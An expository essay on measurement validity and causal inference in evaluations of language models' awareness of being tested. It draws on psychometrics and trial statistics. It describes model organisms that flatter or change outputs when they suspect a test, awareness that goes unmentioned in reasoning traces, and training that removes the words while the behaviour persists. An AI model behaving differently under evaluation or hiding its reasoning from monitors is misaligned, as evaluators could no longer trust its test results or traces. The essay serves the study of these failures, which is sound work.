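# Validity of measured proxies when an intervention changes both the proxy and the behaviour it tracks

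## Proxies, mechanisms and the paths an intervention can take

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of something they cannot observe directly. Exam marks are a proxy for what pupils have learnt. A benchmark score, meaning a model's result on a fixed set of test items, is a proxy for what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A proxy is useful as long as it changes with the thing it stands for. An intervention such as coaching the pupils or retraining the model can break that link by changing the proxy through a route that has little to do with learning or ability. Even if some behaviour of interest changes at the same time, that alone does not show that the intervention worked through the mechanism behind the proxy.

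### A model that mentions tests less and refuses less

Developers check the safety of language models partly by sending them harmful requests and counting refusals. The count is informative only if the model would treat real users the same way, and a model that recognises the test might not. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, sometimes contains a sentence such as "this looks like a test". Evaluation awareness is verbalised when the trace contains such a sentence, and unverbalised when it affects the model, or shows up in its internal activity, without one.

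Suppose a research team edits a model's internal activity. Afterwards the model mentions tests less often and refuses fewer harmful requests. Someone concludes that awareness of the test caused the refusals.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made an edit of this kind in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the neurons (single units inside the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the other sentences in the same traces, then fixed each one at its average value from the other sentences. Mentions of testing and refusals both fell. Earlier experiments had found similar joint changes, and Feng and colleagues point out that a simultaneous change does not show whether the edit affected refusal directly or by changing awareness.

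T is the intervention, here the edit. M is the mechanism, the unobserved state that supposedly produces the behaviour, here the model's recognition of the test. P is the proxy, the rate at which traces mention a test. Y is the behaviour, the rate of refusal. Anyone who concludes that awareness caused the refusals assumes three causal arrows: T to M, M to P, and M to Y. Under this assumption, T affects P and Y only through M, and P affects neither M nor Y.

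### Three more arrows

The intervention T may change the proxy P directly. For example, an edit could suppress the wording that signals recognition but leave the recognition intact, much as a person can learn not to mention a suspicion. Statisticians call this differential measurement error because the proxy's error differs with and without the intervention.

T may also change Y directly. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that traced refusal in ordinary chat models to roughly one direction in the models' internal activity. An edit aimed at awareness can also push along that direction, which would make it "fat-handed", meaning that it changes causes of the behaviour other than its target.

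Finally, P may cause Y. A language model computes each new word from the text before it, so a sentence in the trace about testing can itself influence the answer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares continuations of traces that kept an awareness sentence with continuations of traces from which the researchers cut it. Among continuations with no further talk of testing, keeping a sentence about a capabilities test raised refusal by 0.77 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Keeping a sentence about a safety test raised it by 3.94 points. One weakness is that the first group consists of traces that mentioned testing and then dropped it, while the second consists of traces that never mentioned it. Still, some awareness sentences appear to have a small effect on the answer.

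An arrow from T to P can explain fewer refusals only in combination with another arrow. Each combination below lowers both P and Y.

| Arrows at work | What happens in the case | Did a change in awareness reduce refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| T → M, M → P, M → Y | The edit weakens recognition, and both the wording and the refusals depend on recognition | Yes |
| T → P, T → Y | The edit suppresses the wording and separately weakens refusal | No |
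| T → P, P → Y | The edit suppresses the wording, and the answer changes because the sentence is missing | No, the missing sentence did |
| T → M, M → P, T → Y | The edit weakens recognition, which refusal does not depend on, and separately weakens refusal | No |
| T → M, M → P, P → Y | The edit weakens recognition, so the sentence disappears, and its absence changes the answer | Yes, but only by way of the sentence |

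P and Y show the same falls in every row, so a team that records only these two, with and without the edit, cannot tell which row applies. Several rows can also apply at once. In one model, Feng and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in refusals to the edit's direct effect on refusal.

### What three different claims need

The weakest claim about such data is that **P predicts Y**, which here means that the model refuses more often in rollouts (single sampled runs of the model) that mention a test than in rollouts that do not. This claim requires paired observations of P and Y from the conditions in which someone will use the prediction, but it does not require a causal diagram. For example, a crudely harmful prompt might both look like a test and invite refusal, so a sentence mentioning a test would predict refusal even if neither that sentence nor the model's recognition of a test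 had any effect on refusal.

A stronger claim is that **the change in P that T causes predicts the change in Y**. Testing it requires an experiment with an untreated comparison, so that both changes can be attributed to T, and it requires more than one intervention. A single edit gives only one pair of changes, which can't show whether the next edit that halves the mentions of testing will also reduce refusals. The claim can be true even if M has no effect, provided that every intervention in the relevant range changes P and Y in a steady proportion. Even if P predicts Y well in the unedited model, the claim can fail, because an edit that only removes the wording changes P without changing Y.

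The conclusion in the opening case, that **T changed Y through M**, is stronger still. Statisticians call M a mediator, the part of T's effect that passes through M the indirect effect, and the rest the direct effect. To support the claim, a researcher needs evidence from a source other than P that T changed M, evidence that M affects Y when T's other routes to Y are closed, and an estimate of how much those other routes contribute. A close correlation between P and Y does not provide any of these.

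Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Measurement to Meaning* that the wider the gap between what is measured and what is claimed, the stronger the evidence has to be. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems is decent evidence that a model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra (a criterion), but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning (a construct). Refusal on a given set of prompts is a criterion, and awareness is a construct.

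Language models add a difficulty of their own. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on these models, Lin (2027) describes how the same output often serves as both the measurement of an inner attribute and the outcome of the experiment. A flaw in the measurement then carries over into the causal conclusion, and a confound in the experiment can be mistaken for evidence about the attribute. The refusal case is similar, since one rollout contains both the sentence about testing and the later refusal.

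### Tools for getting at the mechanism

Nobody can observe M directly, but researchers can look for traces of it inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, that reads a property off a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations on the two prompts to get a direction, and a new prompt's probe score is its position along that direction. In each of six open-weight models, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages at a level above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, benchmark questions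 also differ from users' messages in style and subject, so good separation does not by itself show that the probe detects recognition of a test.

In activation steering, a researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the model's activations while the model runs, then observes how the output changes. Steering is therefore an intervention T, and it has the same problem of extra causal paths, because a direction extracted for awareness may overlap with whatever drives refusal.

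Some researchers also work with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property. Because the experimenter knows what the model learnt, they can check a method against it. Feng and colleagues describe one such experiment by Hua and colleagues, in which steering made a model's behaviour under test more like its behaviour in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a cue that this was a test. A method that works on a model organism may still fail on a model that acquired the property in ordinary training.

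### Construct validity and its rival accounts

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Here, the question is whether a probe score or a sentence in a trace measures awareness at all. The term comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed traits such as anxiety, for which there is no definitive measure to check a test against.

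Their answer was the nomological network, a system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If scores also correlate 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, anxiety is the better interpretation. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and confidence in the test grows as the predicted relations are observed.

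Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this approach addressed the wrong question. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition does not include correlations with other attributes. In their view, validation research should instead study the process by which the attribute produces the score, shown in the diagram as the arrow from M to P.

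Philosophers of science have extended the dispute to language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends the older account for studying capabilities because the causal account requires researchers to show that something like reasoning exists as a real attribute inside a model. Research on model internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow subjects and tasks, such as particular places or addition. On a third account, from the psychometricians Messick and Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence warrants a given interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben finds that this account gives too little help in defining the construct.

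Freiesleben's position sensibly avoids extra assumptions when the aim is to describe what a model can do. But someone who claims that T changed Y through M cannot take that position, because the claim already treats M as something in the model that varies and has effects. The claim therefore requires Borsboom's two conditions. Meeting them is not enough to establish it, since a test can satisfy both while the intervention affects the score, or the behaviour, by another path.

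Benchmark designers often fall short of either standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, though 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and similar shares compared it with a human baseline or a more realistic setting. Those comparisons use models as they are and do not show what happens to the score when somebody changes a model.

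### Why validity may not survive an intervention

Cronbach and Meehl saw this problem, and their network includes evidence from interventions as well as passive correlations. They considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than one after uncontrolled experience, and gave coaching as an example. If coaching raises test scores and also improves a pupil's intellectual work at school, the rise supports the test's validity. If it raises scores but does not improve school work, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The correlation between scores and school work before the coaching could be the same in both cases.

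Correlations across language models carry a similar risk. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted the factor models that psychologists use for human abilities to a large set of benchmark results. The dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. But further training changes a model without changing its size, so a correlation caused by differences in size does not show whether such training will move two scores together.

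VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, give the formal version of the argument. Take two indicators of the same mechanism, each equal to M times a constant plus random error:

P₁ = λ₁M + e₁ and P₂ = λ₂M + e₂

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ express how strongly each indicator depends on M. A set of indicators can fit this model very well in ordinary data. The fit does not establish that T acts on the indicators only through M, nor that M affects the outcome while the indicators are inert. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call the model "structural" when those extra assumptions hold, and they show that the assumptions have testable consequences. If a randomised T reaches the indicators only through M, its effect on each indicator must equal the constant for that indicator times its effect on M. It follows that

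(effect of T on P₁) / λ₁ = (effect of T on P₂) / λ₂

For instance, if λ₁ is 0.8 and λ₂ is 0.4, an intervention that lowers P₁ by 0.4 has to lower P₂ by 0.2. If P₂ does not change, the structural reading is wrong, however well the model fitted before the intervention. Failing this test does not show which diagram is right, and passing it proves little because T could act directly on both indicators in those proportions.

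The same equality must hold for any other variable in place of T, including a later outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale and subsequent deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying satisfaction being responsible for all the causal effects. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) recommends formally testing a structural interpretation instead of presuming it from factor analysis.

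It is doubtful that the indicators of evaluation awareness share one mechanism, even before anyone intervenes. Heidari and colleagues had another AI model grade outputs from 0 (no stated awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test), and compared the grades with the probe scores for the same prompts. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every model and layer, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than that of a random direction. This may be partly because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs received a 0, which leaves little variation to correlate. Steering four of the models along the probe direction still raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, so the direction could change the wording of outputs even though it barely predicted how that wording varied between prompts.

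## When the intervention changes the measurement itself

An intervention can change the proxy directly (the arrow from T to P), as when an edit suppresses the wording but not the recognition. Medical researchers have long faced this problem with questionnaires, because treatment can change how patients answer as well as how they feel.

### Patients who come to use a questionnaire differently

The SF-36, a standard health questionnaire, includes the question "Have you been a nervous person?" among its mental-health questions. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* compares patients' answers before and after cancer treatment. After treatment, patients reported less nervousness than their answers to the other mental-health questions would predict. A patient whose mental health had not changed would therefore tend to give a healthier answer to this question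 after treatment. Anyone who used the question alone to judge the treatment would count that shift as an improvement.

Response shift is a change in the meaning of a person's self-reports. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) describe three forms in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*. In recalibration, a patient's standard changes, so that feeling sad "occasionally" indicates a different level of depression after therapy. In reprioritisation, some aspect of the condition, such as feeling disliked, comes to matter more or less to the patient. In reconceptualisation, the patient's idea of the condition changes, for example to include poor sleep. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) note in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* that such changes can threaten the measurement of therapeutic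 change. They can also be a benefit in themselves, since many therapies aim to change how patients judge events.

A measure has the property of measurement invariance if people with the same value of M have the same chance of each score, whatever condition they are in. In a simple model of one question,

P = τ + λM + e

where λ and e are as before and τ is the expected score when M is zero. Invariance requires τ and λ to be the same with and without treatment. Recalibration changes τ, reprioritisation changes λ, and reconceptualisation changes which questions depend on M at all. If M stays at the value m while treatment moves τ₀ to τ₁ and λ₀ to λ₁, the expected score still changes by

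(τ₁ − τ₀) + (λ₁ − λ₀)m

Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues (2017) warn in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* that without measurement invariance, the difference between scores before and after treatment may misrepresent the real change.

How much this matters varies. Verdam and colleagues re-analysed four randomised trials of psychological treatments for insomnia, for loss of meaning after cancer, and for depressive symptoms in people with diabetes. They found signs of response shift in all the treatment groups, but also in some control groups, where it was weaker or went the other way. Allowing for it changed the trial results only marginally. However, they kept only participants who had completed enough of the treatment and the later questionnaire. In the diabetes trial, that left 54 of the 130 people assigned to treatment, so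 the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021) tested measurement invariance in a larger set of records, covering 2,218 patients with generalised anxiety and 3,922 with depression, and found that it held (*Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*). Researchers therefore have to check whether a treatment has distorted the measure, since it does not always do so.

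The usual check compares questions with one another, so it can detect a shift in the nervousness question relative to the rest. Like VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, it misses a treatment that shifts all the answers in proportion. An outside reference can help if it is stable. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* compares adolescents' ratings of their own depression with their clinicians' ratings. The links between the self-rated items and the underlying factors changed in strength during treatment, but the clinicians' ratings were no more stable, since even the number of factors behind them changed over the first assessments.

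### The same awareness, counted as 42 per cent and 11 per cent

A count of test mentions is like a questionnaire with one question, so there are no other questions to compare it with. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of aware rollouts that mention a test, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of unaware rollouts that mention one. Measurement error is differential when either rate differs between the treated and untreated arms of an experiment.

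Suppose that half of the rollouts are aware in both arms, and that the intervention only makes the model less inclined to say so.

| | Untreated arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Truly aware | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 2% |
| Measured rate | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 4% = 42% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% |

The measured rate falls by almost three quarters, although awareness has not changed. If a is the true share of aware rollouts, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the measured rate r is as + (1 − a)f. Solving for a gives

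a = (r − f) / (s − f)

The corrected value is (0.42 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.50 for the untreated arm and (0.11 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.50 for the treated arm, which is the true value in both.

It is a mistake to estimate s and f once, on the unmodified model, and use them everywhere. With the untreated rates, the estimate for the treated arm is (0.11 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 9 per cent. The researcher would then report that awareness had fallen from 50 to 9 per cent, and would trust the figure more because it had been "corrected".

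Even with the right error rates, the corrected figure may be imprecise. The formula breaks down when sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because mentions then carry no information about awareness. *Identification Mathematics*, in the documentation for the statistical package medrobust, gives the equivalent condition that sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) must not add up to one. Near that point, small errors in the inputs cause larger errors in the corrected figure. With 1,000 rollouts per arm and known error rates, its standard error is about 2 percentage points in the untreated arm and 5.5 in the treated arm. If the treated sensitivity were 15 per cent instead of 20, the same 11 per cent mention rate would imply that 69 per cent of rollouts were aware.

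The intervention also changes what a monitor can infer from a single transcript. When a rollout mentions a test, the model is almost certainly aware of being tested in either arm (95 per cent of such rollouts untreated, 91 per cent treated). But among rollouts that do not mention a test, the model is aware in 17 per cent of the untreated arm and 45 per cent of the treated arm. A monitor who assumes the model is unaware whenever it does not mention a test will therefore be wrong far more often after the intervention.

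Something like this may have happened between two versions of Anthropic's Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the rate at which the model identified evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the evaluation unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards can prompt a recognition that was absent during the task, so the first pair of figures does not measure awareness during the task either. Still, the fall in mentions is poor evidence that the newer model noticed less.

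Mentions of being tested can also become more common without any obvious internal change. Heidari and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a model family with published checkpoints from successive training stages. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with any sign of stated awareness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent in the last stage, while the internal direction separating tests from deployment stayed almost identical. This is only a hint that the model's readiness to mention tests had changed, because the signal along the same direction can be stronger or weaker. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight outside the task, and warns that such reasoning may not stay legible in the trace throughout training.

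### What the data allow when the error rates are unknown

Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, worked out how much can be learnt without knowing the error rates. Their example is a 2004 national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens met in small groups to discuss public spending. The organisers assigned discussion leaders at random, and researchers wanted to know whether leaders pulled their groups towards their own preferences. But they asked the leaders for those preferences about a week after the meetings. By then the group might have persuaded its leader, or the leader might have claimed the group's decision as a personal preference in order to look effective.

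In the notation used here, M is the leader's original preference, P is the later report and Y is the group's decision. The error in P depends on Y, whereas in the awareness example it depends on T. In both cases, the error is related to something the researcher wants to compare. Error unrelated to the outcome usually shrinks an estimated effect towards zero, which makes a positive finding conservative, but error that depends on the outcome can create an effect where there is none.

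One question was whether to spend money on roads between major centres or on village roads. Groups chose the major roads 70.6 per cent of the time when their leader reported preferring them and 51.4 per cent of the time otherwise, an apparent effect of 19 points. Imai and Yamamoto first assumed only that leaders were assigned at random and that their reports were at least somewhat informative. Under those assumptions, the true effect could lie anywhere between −86 and +100 points. They then also assumed that leaders reported truthfully whenever the group had decided their way, which lowered the upper limit to 19 points. The range still included zero, as it always will under these assumptions without outside information about how common the true preference was.

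Such information can change the answer. In a survey before the forum, 19 per cent of citizens preferred the major roads. If the leaders resembled those citizens, the effect was between −75 and −46 points, the opposite of the apparent result. Imai and Yamamoto call that assumption tenuous.

They also calculate how much error each conclusion can tolerate. For a choice between hospitals and local clinics, the apparent effect was 50 points, and a positive effect was guaranteed only if the two misclassification rates together did not exceed 14.2 per cent. For a choice between primary and secondary schooling, the apparent effect was smaller, at 35 points, but the limit was higher, at 24.6 per cent. For road improvement against public transport, the limit was 0.2 per cent, so almost any error would undermine the conclusion.

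The same exercise works for the awareness example. Suppose a researcher knows that half of the untreated rollouts are aware and that the treated false-positive rate is 2 per cent, but not the treated sensitivity. The measured 11 per cent then allows all of these:

| Assumed sensitivity in the treated arm | Implied share of aware rollouts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 38% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
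| 11% | 100% |

Awareness has fallen only if the treated model still mentions the test in more than 20 per cent of the rollouts where it recognises that it is being tested. To claim that awareness has halved, the researcher must defend a figure of at least 38 per cent for this share, which is the measure's sensitivity. Publishing both thresholds next to the measured rates would let readers judge the claim.

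### When the words go and the behaviour stays

Training a model not to mention tests intervenes on P about as directly as possible. In a 2026 experiment, such training had opposite effects on the behaviour of two model organisms. The training examples contained neither the behaviours of interest nor the test cues that the experimenter used afterwards, so any effect on behaviour had to come from generalisation.

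One organism, from Hua and colleagues, was built to add type hints (optional notes on data types in Python code) when it believes it is under evaluation. After the training, the rate at which it mentioned evaluation under a test cue fell from 22 per cent to about zero. Its rate of type hints also fell, from 14 to 3 per cent, below the 6 per cent originally seen in ordinary use.

The other organism flatters the user heavily when it suspects a test. Its mentions of being tested fell from 99 to 67 per cent, but the flattery stayed at about 86–89 per cent. When its reasoning treated a test as a real situation, it flattered the user 19 per cent of the time before the training and 69 per cent afterwards. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore predict the behaviour much less accurately after the training.

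The likely explanation is that the second organism had earlier learnt to flatter under test even with its reasoning switched off, so the test cue could trigger flattery without the trace. In the first organism, switching off the reasoning had already brought type hints down to their ordinary level before the new training, so the disappearance of its test-time behaviour is less conclusive than it looks. The organism may have stopped recognising tests, or it may still recognise them but lack the sentences that used to lead to type hints.

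The two organisms differ in base model, behaviour and test cues, so the contrast between their results cannot be confidently attributed to any one of these differences. Training also damaged both organisms. The share of unfinished responses, which the reported rates exclude, rose from about 3 to 17 per cent in the first and from 0.2 to 12.2 per cent in the second. It is unclear which organism, if either, resembles a model that learned to recognise tests during ordinary training.

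A small experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) removed explicit mentions of the evaluation by selection instead of training. It used a simpler version of the type-hint organism, which added type hints 70 per cent of the time when told it was under evaluation and 12 per cent when told it was deployed. Nearly all the additional type hints came with an explicit mention of the evaluation, so these mentions were a good proxy in this condition. When instructed not to reason at all, the organism almost never mentioned the evaluation but still added type hints about 25 per cent of the time under evaluation.

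The researcher then resampled each response that mentioned the evaluation until one did not, up to a limit of 20 attempts. About half of the replacements still contained type hints, although one might have expected a background rate of about 10 per cent. Across all responses the rate was around 40 per cent, higher than with no reasoning at all. The researcher interprets this to mean that reasoning can transmit the effect of the evaluation without naming it, for instance through remarks about professional coding standards. On a rough estimate, such reasoning accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points, a route that bypasses reasoning for 15, and the background rate for 10. This estimate assumes that the route that bypasses reasoning is equally strong in both conditions. The experiment also used prompts that stated the setting outright. The researcher chose them because they gave the largest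 gap, and most other wordings produced much less awareness of either kind.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, also resampled the reasoning of type-hint organisms until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. Type hints were still more common under evaluation than in deployment, by 7.0 percentage points in their main organism and 65.3 points in a smaller model. The 7.0-point gap need not mean that unspoken awareness has little effect, because the organism may not have recognised the test in some of the silent rollouts, which would dilute the gap. On the other hand, some of the gap could come from hints of evaluation in the wording that the detector missed.

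### Checking the proxy again in each arm

The correction formula requires rollouts from each arm in which awareness is known independently of the proxy. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply such labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put the sign § in its final answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the organism put the sign in 99.7 per cent of its answers but called the prompt a test question in only 17.0 per cent of its reasoning traces. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the figures were 99.9 and 20.0 per cent. If the sign is accurate, the sensitivity of the traces was no more than about a fifth. The original model had made such remarks in 34.5 and 43.0 per cent of traces, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that training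 had halved awareness, on questions that the organism recognised as tests almost every time.

The sign needs validating too. Telling the organism that it was not being evaluated reduced the sign's frequency to below 1 per cent, which suggests that the sign depends on recognition and not just on the format of the question. But the sign appeared in only 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14.0 per cent of them. Across all prompts, the sign had a moderate rank correlation with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) and a slight negative one with its remarks about the purpose of a request (−0.09). The sign is therefore a much better ground truth for exam-like questions than for safety tests, where refusal is the behaviour of interest.

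Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to test methods of reading awareness from activations. The best of ten probes reached a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where guessing would give 0.5. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717, and Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. Even these scores are the best from many combinations. Probes built from contrasting prompts, like those Heidari and colleagues used, scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

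All these tools were fitted to the original model and applied to the retrained one, which is much like applying error rates from the untreated arm to the treated arm. Retraining may have moved the internal signal, and refitting the probes on the retrained model would show how much of the failure that explains. Montoya and colleagues had more success, with probe scores of 0.81 and 0.71 on responses stripped of mentions. However, they trained their probes on the contrast between evaluation and deployment prompts, and telling those apart is probably easier than finding which questions within a single benchmark the model took for a test.

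Ordinary models have no built-in sign, so nobody can measure the proxy's sensitivity directly. One partial check is to tell the model outright, in each arm, that it is or is not being tested. If the treated model's behaviour still depends on what it is told, but how often it mentions being tested no longer does, the intervention has damaged the proxy. This check does not measure the proxy's sensitivity when the cues are subtler, and the model may not believe what it is told.

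Researchers can also combine two imperfect measures. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Causal Inference for a Hidden Treatment*, show how an error-prone measurement and a second proxy can together identify the effect of an unobserved variable. Such methods generally require the errors in the two measures to be unrelated once the true state is fixed. That assumption is hard to defend for a sentence in the trace and a probe score from the same model, since one training run or edit can distort both. Feng and colleagues, for example, found that even edits to randomly chosen neurons lowered their probe score. Without a second measure that the intervention does not affect, the fall from 42 to 11 per cent supports only a range of possible awareness rates and does not establish whether awareness rose or fell.

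## When the intervention reaches the behaviour by another route

The second problem, which would remain even if awareness were measured perfectly, is that an edit can change refusal without going through awareness (the arrow from T to Y). Drug trials have long had to deal with the same problem because of the placebo effect. Patients who take a drug that has no effect of its own may recover faster simply because someone treated them, in which case taking the drug predicts recovery even in an experiment.

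### Four conditions for an ideal intervention

The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what an intervention must be like for a change in Y to count as an effect of M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, which in the notation used here are:

1. **T alone sets M.** The usual causes of M no longer influence it. Telling a model that it is talking to a real user fails this condition if the model still picks up signs of a test from the rest of the prompt.
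2. **T does not cause Y by a route that bypasses M.** The placebo effect breaks this condition.
3. **Nothing that causes T also affects Y by a route that bypasses M.** Imagine an experimenter who sets a barometer's needle by hand, but looks up the atmospheric pressure first and sets the needle to match. The needle will go on predicting storms because the pressure influences both the experimenter's choice and the weather.
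4. **T leaves all other causes of Y as they were**, except those on the path from T through M to Y.

A fat-handed intervention breaks the fourth condition and usually opens a route that the second condition forbids. Random assignment does not prevent this. If a researcher assigns the edit to rollouts by coin toss, the third condition holds, but the edit can still change several things at once.

### Thoughts, self-control and the word "democracy"

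To find out whether negative thoughts cause anxiety or merely accompany it, psychologists would have to change the thoughts without changing anything else that affects anxiety. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that they can seldom do so. Interventions on mental states are typically "fat-handed", which means that they change other states besides the target. They are also "soft", which means that they influence the target but don't fully determine it as an ideal intervention would. It is also difficult to find out how fat-handed an intervention was, because that requires good measurements of all the other states it might have changed.

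In a conference paper of the same title, Eronen (2018) claimed that no conceptual tools existed for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. The 2020 article claims, more defensibly, that nobody knows how far such interventions support causal conclusions. It also warns that findings about a population do not carry over to individuals. The same problem arises with rollouts, because an edit could reduce mentions of testing on one set of prompts and refusals on a different set, and both averages would fall.

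Sometimes it is doubtful whether the intervention reached its target. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) discuss ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that people who have just resisted cookies should do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, but nobody had validated the tasks that were supposed to use up self-control. When Wimmer and colleagues tested one of the most popular, in which participants cross out letters according to complicated rules, they found no evidence that it affected self-control. A rival theory attributes the poorer performance to lower motivation and shifts in attention, which would be a route from T to Y that bypasses M. There may be little to explain, since a replication across many laboratories found an effect close to zero.

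Survey experiments make the side effects easier to see, because researchers can ask respondents what else they inferred. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country six months away from a nuclear bomb and asked whether they would support using military force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, so that the researchers could measure how that belief affects support for war. But in the simplest version of the experiment, the word "democracy" also shifted all ten of the other beliefs the researchers asked about. Respondents who read it were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied to the United States and traded with it.

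Dafoe and colleagues call the condition that failed here information equivalence. If Z is the wording and B is a respondent's belief about some background feature, the condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every respondent, meaning that each would hold the same background beliefs whichever version they read. It follows from an assumption that economists call the exclusion restriction, that the wording affects the answer only through the belief of interest. This is essentially Woodward's second condition.

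The shifts were predictable, because democracies are richer on average and more often allied to the United States, and respondents drew the inferences these correlations support. Language models learn from text that contains the same correlations, so telling a model that it is being tested may well change more than its belief about being tested.

The researchers tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about these and closely related traits, but large differences remained in beliefs about its region, wealth and religion. A story in which chance decided the form of government worked best. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, while in the other the bullet hits the president's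 shoulder and the democracy survives. Respondents then had little reason to infer anything else about the country from its form of government.

The same remedy worked less well in a study of subsidised childcare, where a lottery allocated the places. Respondents who read that they had lost may have concluded that their employer offered few places, while those who read that they had won may have concluded that it offered many.

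In all three versions of the nuclear scenario, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy. The original conclusion therefore held, although the simplest experiment could not have established it.

### Overlapping directions in a language model

Steering can go wrong in a similar way when a direction extracted for some other trait overlaps with the one that governs refusal. Let v be the direction for awareness and r the direction for refusal, each with length one. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them:

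c = v · r

Subtracting λ times v from the activations also moves them by λc against the refusal direction. If c is 0.3 and λ is 10, this shift is 3 units, in addition to any effect the edit has on awareness.

Such an overlap can come from the prompts that researchers use to find v. If the test prompts are more harmful on average than the deployment prompts, the difference between the two sets of activations will contain some refusal. Researchers can use v − cr instead, which has no overlap with r, or otherwise design the edit to preserve refusal. Even after they remove the overlap at one layer, later layers can still turn what remains into a change in refusal.

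Directions with different names can also have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two explanations of why models behave differently when tested: scheming, in which a model conceals goals of its own, and sycophancy, in which it does what it believes researchers expect. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, to select features linked to each explanation. The scheming features related to concerns such as getting caught, and the sycophancy features to concerns such as receiving a good rating.

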